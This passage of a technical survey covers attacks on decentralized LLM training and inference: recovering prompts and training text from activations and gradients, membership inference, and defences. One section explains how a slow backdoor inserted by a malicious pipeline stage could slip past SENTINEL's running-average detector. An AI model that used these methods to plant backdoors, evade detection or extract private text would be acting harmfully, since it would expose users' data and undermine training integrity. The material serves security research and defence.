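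SENTINEL also assumes that fewer than half the workers on every stage are malicious. This is stricter than an honest majority overall, because an attacker needs to dominate only one stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment makes a dangerous concentration unlikely if the total number b of malicious workers satisfies

$$b \leq \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

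where p is the number of stages, d is the number of workers per stage and ε is the acceptable probability of failure. With 16 stages, 100 workers on each and ε = 1%, the formula allows about 31% of all workers to be malicious. With eight workers on each stage, as in the main experiments, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing.

The formula is conservative, but small stages are still risky. If a quarter of the 128 workers were malicious and were assigned to stages at random, there would be a roughly 80% chance of at least one stage having four or more attackers among its eight workers. The experiments avoided this by spreading the attackers evenly. Coordination also makes attacks harder to handle. SENTINEL worked when up to 60% of the attackers acted at the same moment, but raised many more false alarms beyond that.

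### The untested case of a slow backdoor

Nobody has tested SENTINEL against a backdoor like Ersoy and colleagues', and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that remain open. In their closest test, attackers who knew how SENTINEL worked kept their own running averages and sent values that drifted from those averages towards a chosen target. SENTINEL caught all of them. But the attack was meant to wreck training, and it did so when there was no verification, with a final loss of 7.78. A backdoor that hardly affects the loss may be much harder to detect.

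The running average could even hide a slow change. Suppose an attacker is the only worker on its stage and shifts an activation by c at every step. The average follows, and the gap between them settles at

$$\frac{c}{1 - \beta}$$

With β = 0.9 and c = 0.001, the gap never exceeds 0.01, even though the activation moves by 5 over 5,000 steps. Honest workers on the same stage would slow the average's drift, but their activations would gradually move too, because a stage backdoor changes parameters and workers on a stage average their parameters. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave it to robust aggregation to handle dishonesty during that averaging.

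The trigger may also never occur during training. The verifiers would then see the altered layers only on ordinary text, where the attacker has tried to keep their behaviour normal. The proof about undetected tampering doesn't rule out this attack, because it covers how well training converges and not what the model does after a trigger.

### Reading prompts from activations

A participant can read private text without altering anything, so a detector of false values won't catch it. The risk is clearest in split inference, where the private text is the user's prompt.

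An activation at some position depends on the whole prompt up to that point, so one might expect it to be hard to decode. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, found that it mostly reflects the token at that position. They compared two sentences that were identical except for the words "dog" and "cat". After the first layer, the activations differed a lot at that word and only slightly at the words that followed. They write this as

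$$e_i = g(t_i) + \epsilon(t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

where e_i is the activation at position i, t_i is the token there, and ε is a comparatively small adjustment for the earlier tokens. Activations for the same token therefore form a cluster, and reading a prompt becomes a matter of deciding which cluster each activation belongs to.

The attacker serves some layers in a network like Petals, where volunteers run a large model together, and also uses the network as an ordinary customer. It submits its own prompts, records the activations that arrive at its layers, and trains a classifier to recover the tokens from them. It needs no access to anyone else's layers, so keeping their parameters secret wouldn't stop the attack.

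With many queries and text similar to the victim's, the classifier recovered more than 90% of tokens. At layer 32 of GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of the tokens in Wikipedia prompts but only 61% of those in a set of questions and answers from another field, because about a quarter of the tokens in that set were missing from its training data. Luo and colleagues brought accuracy back above 90% by inserting the missing tokens into random sequences. An attacker with few queries and no sample text still usually recovered more than half the tokens.

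### Exact recovery when the weights are public

If the attacker has the parameters of the earlier layers, it can do better still. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, recover a prompt one token at a time:

- The attacker runs each token in the vocabulary through the earlier layers and picks the one whose activation is closest to the first activation it received.
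- It keeps that token fixed, tries every possible second token after it, and compares the results with the second activation.
- It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

This works because most language models process tokens from left to right, so the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the earlier ones, which the attacker has already found. For a vocabulary of 128,000 and a prompt of 50 tokens, the attacker tries at most 6.4 million candidates, compared with about 10²⁵⁵ if it guessed whole prompts. Thomas and colleagues also used a language model to pick likely tokens to try first, which reduced the average search to about 100 candidates per position. A 50-token prompt then took around two minutes. The attacker has to accept near matches because different GPUs round the same calculation slightly differently.

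The table shows how recovery changes with depth. The first three rows give the share of 1,000 prompts, each at most 50 tokens long, that Thomas and colleagues recovered without error. The last row gives the share of tokens that Luo and colleagues recovered with a much weaker method, which compares each activation with one example per token.

| Method and model | Layer 1 or 2 | Layer 10 or 11 | Layer 20 or 21 | Layer 26 or 30 |
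|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token, Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Token by token, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Token by token, Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled activations | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Nearest example, GPT-2 | 77% | 45% | 29% | 11% |

Prompts are harder to recover from the output of a deeper layer if the attacker has very little data, but hardly any harder if the attacker can run the earlier layers itself. Some networks let users run the first few layers on their own machines. If the model is public, this would hide the text from an eavesdropper who doesn't know which model is in use, but not from the participant that runs the next layers, which can also run the first ones.

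### Shuffling, noise and splitting the prompt

The third row of the table concerns a proposed defence. Inference is thousands of times slower when the whole computation is encrypted, so PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, three systems for private inference, let some participants see activations in shuffled order. Their papers argue that there are far too many possible orders to search.

If someone shuffles the entries within an activation, the attacker in Thomas and colleagues' method sorts both that activation and each candidate before comparing them, which avoids searching through the possible orders. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). Two different activations could in principle contain the same numbers in different orders, but with thousands of entries this almost never happens.

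Shuffling the token positions also fails, because only one of the shuffled activations can come from the first token alone. The attacker compares its candidates for the first token with all the activations, removes the match, and looks for the second token in the same way. With both kinds of shuffling combined, the attack still recovered 97.6–99.9% of prompts perfectly.

Another obvious defence is to add random noise to activations. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports that the attack remained effective against various noise-based defences. The noise must be large enough to make tokens hard to tell apart, but small enough for the remaining layers to produce a good answer. Lu and colleagues describe the same dilemma in training, where an attacker can filter out weak noise and strong noise makes training much less efficient.

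*Hidden No More* proposes splitting the prompt instead, with a scheme called Cascade in which each party handles only some of the token positions. The resulting gaps make token-by-token matching harder. If two unknown tokens come before the next one the attacker can see, the attacker has to guess all three together, which means about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations for a vocabulary of 128,000. Thomas and colleagues report that Cascade resists both their own attack and earlier ones, while avoiding most of the overhead of encryption.

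A classifier like Luo and colleagues' could be a harder test for Cascade, since it decodes each activation without needing the neighbouring tokens. It might still reveal the words that one party handles, and a single word, such as a diagnosis, can be sensitive. Cascade also depends on the parties not pooling what they see.

### Recovering private training text

The same leak exists during training. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) places an attacker at the third of six stages while the network fine-tunes a public model on private text. The attacker follows the protocol and records the activations it receives.

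The attacker can't see the current parameters of the earlier stages, which change during training, so it runs Wikipedia text through the original public model instead. It then trains a second language model to turn the resulting activations back into text. The substitution works because fine-tuning changes activations very little in the early layers. Even in the later layers, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations for the same text stayed above 0.5.

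Dai and colleagues tested the attack on randomly generated profiles of fictional people. The table shows how often the attacker recovered a detail exactly, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Model | Email address | Phone number | Home address | Birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55% | 25% | 56% | 100% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 62% | 42% | 57% | 99% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 42% | 16% | 41% | 95% |

Many of the failures had only one or two wrong characters in a long number. Dai and colleagues also tried prompting the fine-tuned model for the details, but this revealed far less than watching the training traffic. It recovered at most 18% of the email addresses and 1% of the phone numbers, even when the prompt included other facts about the person.

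Recovery became less accurate when the attacker held a later stage, but the reconstructed text remained partly readable. The choice of attack model mattered more. When its architecture differed from the victim's, the output was mostly useless, with perplexities in the hundreds or thousands in many tests. This is a small obstacle in practice, because participants can usually work out the architecture from the layers they hold.

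Dai and colleagues chose activations because the usual way of reconstructing text from parameter gradients requires the whole model and its full gradient, which a server in federated learning normally has but a stage holder does not.

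## Reconstructing private text from shared gradients

A server in federated learning can recover a client's text from the client's update, even though it doesn't see activations. If the client takes one training step, its update is the gradient multiplied by −η, where η is the learning rate, so the server can divide by −η to get the gradient. Reconstructing training data from gradients or updates is called gradient inversion.

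### How text gets into a gradient

A language model's input embeddings form a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's row whenever the token occurs. If the output layer has its own matrix, the input row of a token that doesn't occur in the training text can't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero. A hospital that trains on "The patient has diabetes." sends non-zero gradient rows for those four words and zeros for nearly every other token. The server can list the words without any calculation, though the rows don't show their order.

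Many models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use one embedding matrix for both input and output. The output layer gives every token some probability, which adds a gradient to every row, so the nonzero rows no longer reveal which tokens were in the client's text. Clients also often freeze the embeddings and so send no gradient for them.

The other layers also reveal text. A linear layer multiplies each token's vector z_i by a weight matrix W. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output for token i, then

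$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} z_i^\top g_i$$

where T is the number of tokens in the batch. Each column of this matrix is a weighted sum of the inputs. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), with g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (1, −1). The first column is then 3 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 1, 7), and the second is (1, −1, 1). An attacker who sees the two columns doesn't know the inputs, but does know that they lie in the same plane as the columns.

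### Guessing until the gradients match

In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han recovered data by trial and error. The attacker starts with a random input x′ and label y′, computes their gradient, and adjusts them to make it resemble the client's:

$$\min_{x', y'} \; \lVert \nabla L(x', y') - \nabla L(x, y) \rVert^2$$

This search suits images because pixel values can change by small amounts. Words are discrete, so the search may end at a vector between several word embeddings, or find the right words in the wrong order.

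Later attacks used a language model to guide the search. LAMP (2022) alternates between adjusting the vectors and rearranging the words, favoring arrangements that read like natural text. FILM (2022) recovers the tokens from the embedding gradients and arranges them by beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the few most promising candidates at each step.

*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) compares these attacks with its own and with DAGER, an exact method from 2024. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how well the recovered words match the original ones, regardless of order. The tests used BERT and short English sentences from the CoLA dataset.

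| Attack | 1 sentence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Leakage from Gradients* | 58.6 | 36.2 | 34.8 | 16.1 |
| LAMP | 83.9 | 56.4 | 39.8 | 35.8 |
| FILM | 84.0 | 56.6 | 43.2 | 37.1 |
| DAGER | 99.6 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 63.6 |
| FedSpy-LLM | 94.5 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 79.8 |

### DAGER's exact test

DAGER replaces the guessing with a yes-or-no test based on the plane in the example above. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, restate the theorem behind it. If T is smaller than the model's hidden dimension d (the length of each token's vector), and the g_i are linearly independent, then the columns of the gradient span exactly the same space as the inputs. An attacker can therefore check any candidate vector z by measuring its distance from that space:

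$$D(z) = \lVert z - zP \rVert$$

Here P is the matrix that projects a vector onto the space. In the example, the true input (1, 0, 2) has a distance of 0, and a wrong candidate such as (1, 1, 0) has a distance of about 1.2.

For a model that reads from left to right, DAGER first tests every token in the vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer. It then builds longer and longer prefixes from the tokens that pass, runs each prefix through the first layer, and tests the output against the second layer's gradient. A correct prefix passes regardless of what follows, because later tokens don't affect its activations. BERT reads in both directions, so the attacker has to test whole sentences, which is much slower and explains some of DAGER's decline in the table.

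The test stops working once the batch has about as many tokens as the hidden dimension d, which is 3 in the example. With a third independent input and three layer outputs instead of two, the gradient's columns could span all of three-dimensional space. Every candidate would then have a distance of 0, so the test would accept the whole vocabulary.

Meerza and colleagues' results for GPT-2, which has d = 768, fit this limit well. On film reviews, DAGER scored 75.3 with batches of 32 (about 670 words) and zero with batches of 64 (about 1,340 words). On CoLA sentences, which are shorter, it scored 86.3 with batches of 64 (about 500 words) and 24.2 with batches of 128 (about 1,000 words).

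A wider model raises the limit on how much text an attack can recover. With 32 CoLA sentences, FedSpy-LLM's recovery score was 66.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and 87.2 on the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Recovery by another client

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary client can recover other clients' exact sentences from the average of everyone's updates, which is all it sees. The limit had seemed to prevent this, because the average usually mixes far more than d tokens.

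The attacker follows the protocol and keeps two consecutive versions of the shared model. Their difference, divided by the step size, is the average gradient G of all c clients. Subtracting the attacker's own gradient leaves the average of the others:

$$R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{adv}}}{c - 1}$$

For instance, if five clients average 2.0 for some parameter and the attacker sent 4.0, the other four average (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5. The attack then repeats four steps:

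- **List the tokens.** The attacker reads them from the non-zero rows of the input embedding gradient.
- **Propose sentences.** A beam search builds candidates from these tokens. It prefers a next token that the language model finds likely and whose row in the output layer's gradient points away from the model's internal state after the words so far. Training moves parameters against the gradient, so training on "the cat sat on the mat" pushes the output row for "mat" towards the state that follows "the cat sat on the".
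- **Verify them.** The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and looks for it in R.
- **Subtract them.** The attacker removes the gradients of all verified sentences from R, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

Verification relies on the fact that a sentence's whole gradient enters the average at one scale. For each token in the candidate, the attacker estimates

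$$\beta_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\langle g_{\text{tok}}, r_{\text{tok}} \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{tok}} \rVert^2}$$

where g_tok is the candidate's gradient for that token's embedding and r_tok is the matching row of R. If three tokens give 0.010, 0.010 and 0.010, the sentence was probably in the data. If they give 0.010, 0.002 and −0.004, it probably wasn't. A common word such as "the" appears in many sentences, so its row is a mixture and its estimate is unreliable. The attack therefore needs only three tokens to agree, one of them near the end so that it doesn't mistake a fragment for the full sentence.

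A second check must give the same scale. It uses the first feed-forward layer, and it depends on an unusual design called parallel residual, in which a block's attention and feed-forward layers both read the block's input. The first feed-forward layer then sees each token without any context, so the attacker can calculate its activation a_tok for every token in the list. The layer's gradient is

$$\sum_{\text{tok}} d_{\text{tok}} \, a_{\text{tok}}^\top$$

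and the attacker can solve for the unknown d_tok, which summarises what followed that token in the clients' text. This can have a unique solution as long as the number of distinct tokens doesn't exceed the width of the feed-forward layer. That layer is wider than d, and repeated tokens count only once, so the attack can handle much more text than DAGER can.

In the main example, four clients besides the attacker each trained Pythia-160M on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, or up to 2,048 tokens in total, compared with d = 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences. Seven more passes, each after subtracting what the attack had already found, recovered another 49. All 100 were exact, and the attack accepted no false sentences. In other tests, the attack recovered 123 of 128 sentences from emails at the energy company Enron, including names and phone numbers, and 117 of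 128 from medical papers.

Secure aggregation alone wouldn't prevent this, because the attack needs only the sum of the updates.

### Limits of the client attack

The abstract gives a best result of 80.2% for gradients that mix up to four times as many tokens as d. This presumably refers to GPT-J-6B (d = 4,096) with 1,024 sentences of 16 tokens, since no other model in the main experiments was tested at exactly that ratio. The paper also reports a higher rate, 123 of 128 (96%).

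Recovery falls towards zero as the amount of text grows. On Pythia-160M, the attack recovered fewer than 80 of 512 sentences of 16 tokens. The total number of sentences matters more than the number of clients. With 512 shorter sentences, the attack recovered 43% in one arrangement of clients and batch sizes and 41% in another.

Longer text is also harder to recover. With 32 Enron texts in the gradient, recovery was perfect up to a limit of 48 tokens per text and dropped sharply at 96. About a fifth of the accepted sentences were wrong at 64 tokens and a third at 96, so the abstract's claim of 100% precision holds only for shorter text.

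Few current models use parallel residual blocks. Without the feed-forward check, the attack accepted 57 sentences across all its tests on GPT-2, and 38 of them were exact. On Mistral-7B, it recovered seven of 32. The attack also requires clients to train all the parameters, including both embedding matrices. When Shrikanth and colleagues removed the comparison with the output layer's gradient, the number of recovered sentences fell from 100 to zero. Freezing the embedding and output matrices, as most LoRA training does, would therefore probably stop this version of the attack.

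### Comparing the conditions

In the other recent attacks, the attacker is on the server and sees one client's gradient before any averaging. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) focuses on long texts and large batches, and Kalikman and colleagues focus on imprecise gradients. UTR, the adapter attack in the table's last row, comes from *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The table shows a typical test of each attack without any defence. ROUGE-L is like ROUGE-1 but requires the matching words to be in the right order.

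| Attack | Parameters trained | Model | Text in the gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client attack | All | Pythia-160M | 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens, from four clients | 78% of sentences exact |
| SOMP | All | GPT-J-6B | 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens | ROUGE-L 76 |
| TIGER | All | Gemma-3-4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | ROUGE-L 92 |
| FedSpy-LLM | A variant of LoRA | GPT-2 | 4 short sentences | ROUGE-1 62 |
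| UTR | Wide adapters | Two layers of Qwen2.5-7B | 128 short sentences | ROUGE-1 100 |

These results can't be ranked against each other. TIGER's result of 92 comes from 128 tokens, a small fraction of what SOMP or the client attack had to separate. The results also use different measures, and a reconstruction with one wrong word in every sentence can have a high ROUGE score without recovering any sentence exactly.

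This may explain a surprising result in Shrikanth and colleagues' comparison, where DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no exact sentences, even from small batches. DAGER can't recover a sentence's final token, because the model never uses that token to predict another, so an otherwise perfect reconstruction counts as a failure. Shrikanth and colleagues also had to write their own version of SOMP. Their new attack scored higher on partial recovery in almost all settings, but the zero scores for exact recovery make the older attacks look weaker than they are.

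### Larger batches and rounded gradients

SOMP uses the same idea as the client attack's subtraction step, but it allows approximate matches. It first narrows the vocabulary to tokens that fit the gradients of the individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A beam search turns these tokens into candidate sentences. SOMP then looks for a small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the observed one:

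$$g_{\text{mix}} \approx \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i g_i$$

It adds the best-matching candidate to the set S, recalculates all the weights α_i, subtracts the result and looks for the next candidate.

On GPT-J-6B with long film reviews, increasing the batch size from four to 16 lowered SOMP's ROUGE-L from 89 to 76 and DAGER's from 58 to 32. DAGER did well on a single long review, so mixing several texts causes more trouble than length does. With the short CoLA sentences, the two methods were only five points apart at a batch size of 16. Li and Li report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128, and that letting clients take several local steps before sending an update doesn't prevent recovery.

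TIGER addresses DAGER's sensitivity to small numerical errors. DAGER accepts a token only if its distance from the gradient's span is below a tiny threshold, and these errors can push every correct token over it. TIGER starts with random vectors, moves them to reduce their total distance from the spans of the first 15 layers, and only then chooses the nearest tokens in the vocabulary. An error in one layer matters less because the other layers can outweigh it.

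Many clients compute or send gradients with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones to save memory and bandwidth. With four passages of 16 tokens, this rounding lowered TIGER's ROUGE-1 from 99.1 to 94.5 and DAGER's to zero. The rounded gradients still contained nearly all the text, so DAGER's failure didn't show that they were private. Batch size still limits TIGER, however, because Kalikman and colleagues note that it too loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches d.

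### What adapters change

A client that trains only an adapter sends far fewer numbers, but those numbers can still be very revealing. Chen and colleagues studied bottleneck adapters, small networks that narrow each token's vector, set negative values to zero and widen the vector again. For one neuron in the narrowing layer, with weights w and bias b, the gradients have the ratio

$$\frac{\nabla w}{\nabla b} = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i z_i}{\sum_i \delta_i}$$

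where the sums cover the inputs that activate the neuron and δ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's output for input i. If only one input activates the neuron, the ratio is exactly that input. If several do, it is a weighted mixture of them.

One adapter sits directly after the frozen embedding layer, so its inputs are embeddings of single tokens. The server checks whether the embedding of each token in the vocabulary lies in the span of the ratios, much as DAGER does. It then assembles sentences from the tokens that pass, discards ungrammatical or incoherent ones, and tests the rest against an adapter further up.

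On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack recovered essentially all the text from batches of up to 128 sentences. On GPT-2 Large, it did equally well with CoLA but scored zero on both sets of film reviews once the batch reached 64 sentences. Chen and colleagues prove that the attack can't distinguish more independent tokens than the narrow layer has neurons, which is 640 for GPT-2 Large and more for Qwen. Narrower adapters did reduce recovery in their tests. This limit explains the failure on GPT-2 better than their suggestion that its left-to-right attention may be responsible, because Qwen2.5 has left-to-right attention too.

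These adapters were half as wide as the model, so the result says little about LoRA, and Chen and colleagues write that their attack wouldn't directly apply to it. In LoRA, the gradient of A is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \sum_i z_i^\top (g_i B^\top)$$

Its columns are again mixtures of the inputs, but it has only r columns. With r = 8 and a batch of 60 tokens, they span at most eight of the 60 dimensions that the inputs occupy. Most of the true inputs lie outside that span, so a test like DAGER's would tend to reject correct tokens.

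FedSpy-LLM tries to compensate by matching gradients as the 2019 attack did and penalising vectors outside the span. It then orders the tokens by checking which partial sentence has a gradient most like the full gradient. The next table gives Meerza and colleagues' ROUGE-1 scores for four CoLA sentences. SLoRA is a version of LoRA for federated learning, and FedAdapter uses bottleneck adapters.

| Model | All parameters | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
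|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Adapters reduced the recovery of word order more than the recovery of individual words. On GPT-2, the score for pairs of adjacent words (ROUGE-2) fell from 91 to 40 with SLoRA and to 33 with FedAdapter. Exact recovery therefore became much harder, but half the words from a medical note could still identify a patient or reveal a diagnosis.

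FedAdapter's score of 46 from four sentences looks inconsistent with UTR's score of 100 from 128 sentences. The adapters' design most likely explains the difference, since UTR depends on a wide adapter that receives token embeddings directly, and a federation can choose not to put one in that position.

The attack can also be slow. FedSpy-LLM took about 39 hours with BERT and nine with GPT-2 on batches of four clinical notes. The client attack took about a minute or less on 32 very short sentences.

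### Why clipping may not help

In Shrikanth and colleagues' test, clipping made no difference, and the attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. One would expect this if the client clips its whole gradient, because multiplying the gradient by one number leaves all the directions unchanged. Verification also estimates a separate scale β for each sentence, so it accounts for the rescaling.

Meerza and colleagues found that clipping did reduce recovery, but much of the text could still be recovered. With four film reviews and BERT, the ROUGE-1 score of their attack, FedSpy-LLM, fell from 77 to 63. The attack gives more weight to layers with larger gradients, so it may depend more on gradient size. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging, as differentially private training normally does, would also change how much each example contributes to the average.

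Another simple defence is to send only the largest entries of the gradient. In Chen and colleagues' tests, UTR still recovered about 65% of the text when clients dropped 90% of the entries, 25% when they dropped 99%, and less than 5% when they dropped 99.9%. They say that last setting destroys the model's usefulness but give no measurements. Covenant-72B's peers drop about 98% of their entries each round and still train successfully, but they save most of what they drop for later rounds, which could eventually reveal more of the text.

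### How much noise is enough, and what it costs

Adding Gaussian noise to the shared gradient looked much more effective. The client attack recovered no exact sentences at any non-zero noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tested. They didn't measure how these noise levels affected the model's accuracy, so the test doesn't show whether the model would still be accurate enough to use.

It also doesn't show that the text was safe. Verification allows an error of only about half a percent, so a little noise could make the attack reject correct sentences that a more tolerant attack would accept. That has already happened to DAGER. Kalikman and colleagues added noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient and measured ROUGE-1 on Gemma-3-4B, with passages of 16 tokens:

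| σ | DAGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

TIGER recovered almost the whole passage at the smallest amount of noise, a level that would have seemed sufficient if only DAGER had been tested. The same noise was much more protective with a batch of eight passages, where a score of 19 may reflect little more than common words.

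The same team also fine-tuned Gemma on questions about fictional events to measure how noise affects accuracy. Accuracy barely changed until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table, and fell to the level of random guessing by σ = 1. For this model and task, then, a client with a reasonably large batch could add enough noise to defeat TIGER with almost no loss of accuracy.

Other models may tolerate much less noise. Meerza and colleagues didn't test BERT with σ above 0.00001 because accuracy dropped substantially. At that level, FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 was still 71.5, or 59.1 when they added clipping. The two studies' limits differ by a factor of about 1,000, but σ is hard to compare between models because its effect depends on the size of the gradients. A σ that protects private text in one model with little loss of accuracy may give too little protection in another or make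 it far less accurate.

Chen and colleagues' measurements don't establish their claim that noise strong enough to stop UTR makes the model unusable. A noise setting of 2 cut recovery below 2%, but they measured accuracy at a setting of 10, where BERT scored 69%, compared with 81% with almost no noise. The loss of accuracy at 2 could be much smaller. Their server also adds the noise after combining the clients' gradients. Because the server is the attacker in their scenario, it would already have seen the originals, so clients would be protected only if they added the noise before sending their gradients.

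The server's choice of optimiser can also stop an attack. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average before applying it, the client attack recovered nothing. In the first round, this rescaling makes almost every entry the same size, leaving little information beyond the signs. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attacker who accounts for the optimiser might still succeed. Similarly, a noise level chosen because it defeats a known attack might fail against a different one. Differential privacy is used because its guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's method.

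## Membership inference and extraction of memorised text

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. An attacker who can't reconstruct a client's text may still be able to do this, but must already have the record or a very good guess at it. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example of a patient whose record helped to train a cancer model. Anyone who learns that the record was used can infer that the patient has cancer.

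### Choosing between two hypotheses

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model's loss on it is low. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the attack can wrongly flag a stock phrase the model never trained on or miss an unusual diagnosis that was in the training set.

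The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, asks instead what loss to expect for this particular record. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, some with the record and some without it. The losses of each group give a mean and a standard deviation, and the attacker checks which group the target model's loss ℓ fits better. If both groups have the same standard deviation σ, and the losses are normally distributed, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

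$$\Lambda = \exp\left(\frac{(\ell - \mu_{\text{out}})^2 - (\ell - \mu_{\text{in}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose models trained without the record have a mean loss of 2.0, models trained with it have a mean of 1.5, and σ is 0.2. If the target model's loss is 1.55, then

$$\Lambda = \exp\left(\frac{0.45^2 - 0.05^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right) = e^{2.5} \approx 12$$

The evidence is about 12 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker who started with even odds should now be 92% sure that the record is a member. If only one candidate record in 1,000 is a member, however, the same evidence raises the probability to just over 1%.

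No test has a higher true positive rate than the likelihood ratio test at a given false positive rate, provided that the two distributions are right. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), the attack may be weaker when real losses don't follow a normal distribution.

### Why false positives matter most

Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are members. A test that detects half the members and wrongly flags 5% of the others gives 500 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones. A test that detects only 20% of members but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others gives 200 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The second test misses more members but is much more dangerous to the people it identifies. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) notes that in real applications most records are non-members, and that high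 false positive rates make most attacks impractical.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a membership inference attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, because average accuracy does not show whether the attack can identify anyone with confidence. They compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone. In their test on CIFAR-10, the simple loss attack was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it was most confident of membership.

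Many papers still report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In the example above, the AUC would be 0.96, but the attacker would detect only 28% of members if false positives were kept at 0.1%. To stay within that limit, the attacker could classify texts as members only if their loss was below about 1.38, which would exclude the text with a loss of 1.55.

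### What a server can test

In ordinary training, an outsider usually sees only the finished model. According to Bai and colleagues, an attacker in joint training can also be an insider, see many versions of the model, see gradients and interfere with training.

An attacker who sees many rounds should do better, because each round gives another measurement. If two rounds were independent and each favoured membership by 12 to 1, together they would favour it by 144 to 1. Losses in neighbouring rounds are closely related, so the gain is smaller. It may be very small for language models, which are already pre-trained and change little after the first few rounds. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an older attack that tracks how quickly the model improves on a record. The attack's AUC was between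 0.39 and 0.66.

Seeing one client's update helps an attacker far more. Deng and colleagues' own attack, ProjRes, needs only one gradient from one round. It relies on the same geometry as DAGER, the reconstruction attack described earlier. The server runs the suspected record through the model, takes the vector that enters the trainable layer, and measures its distance from the space spanned by the client's gradient. A distance near zero indicates that the record was in the client's training data. The server doesn't need to train reference models or search for the text.

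The tests had 30 clients, each training wide adapters on batches of 16 texts. The table gives the AUC.

| Model | CoLA (short sentences) | Yelp (tips) | SST (review sentences) | IMDB (full reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| GPT2-Large | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

None of seven older attacks exceeded 0.75. One of them, FedMIA, uses the other clients' updates as examples of gradients computed without the record, so it doesn't need reference models like LiRA's. It did little better than guessing on the two largest models.

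These results are strong, but each test used only 100 members and 100 non-members, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a fixed threshold, the attack detected 84% of members on Yelp with no false positives, but zero out of 100 is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 3%. Because of hardware limits, Deng and colleagues ran only the first two layers of Llama and Qwen when they measured the attack's resource use, and the AUCs for those models may also come from only two layers.

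The claim that LoRA is vulnerable needs a larger caveat. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack's AUC with LoRA was still 0.96 with 1,024 sentences in a batch, but the LoRA rank was r = 2,560, half the width of the model. The federated experiments described earlier mostly used ranks like 4 or 16. At those ranks, most true members of a large batch would fail the test, for the same reason that LoRA hampers DAGER.

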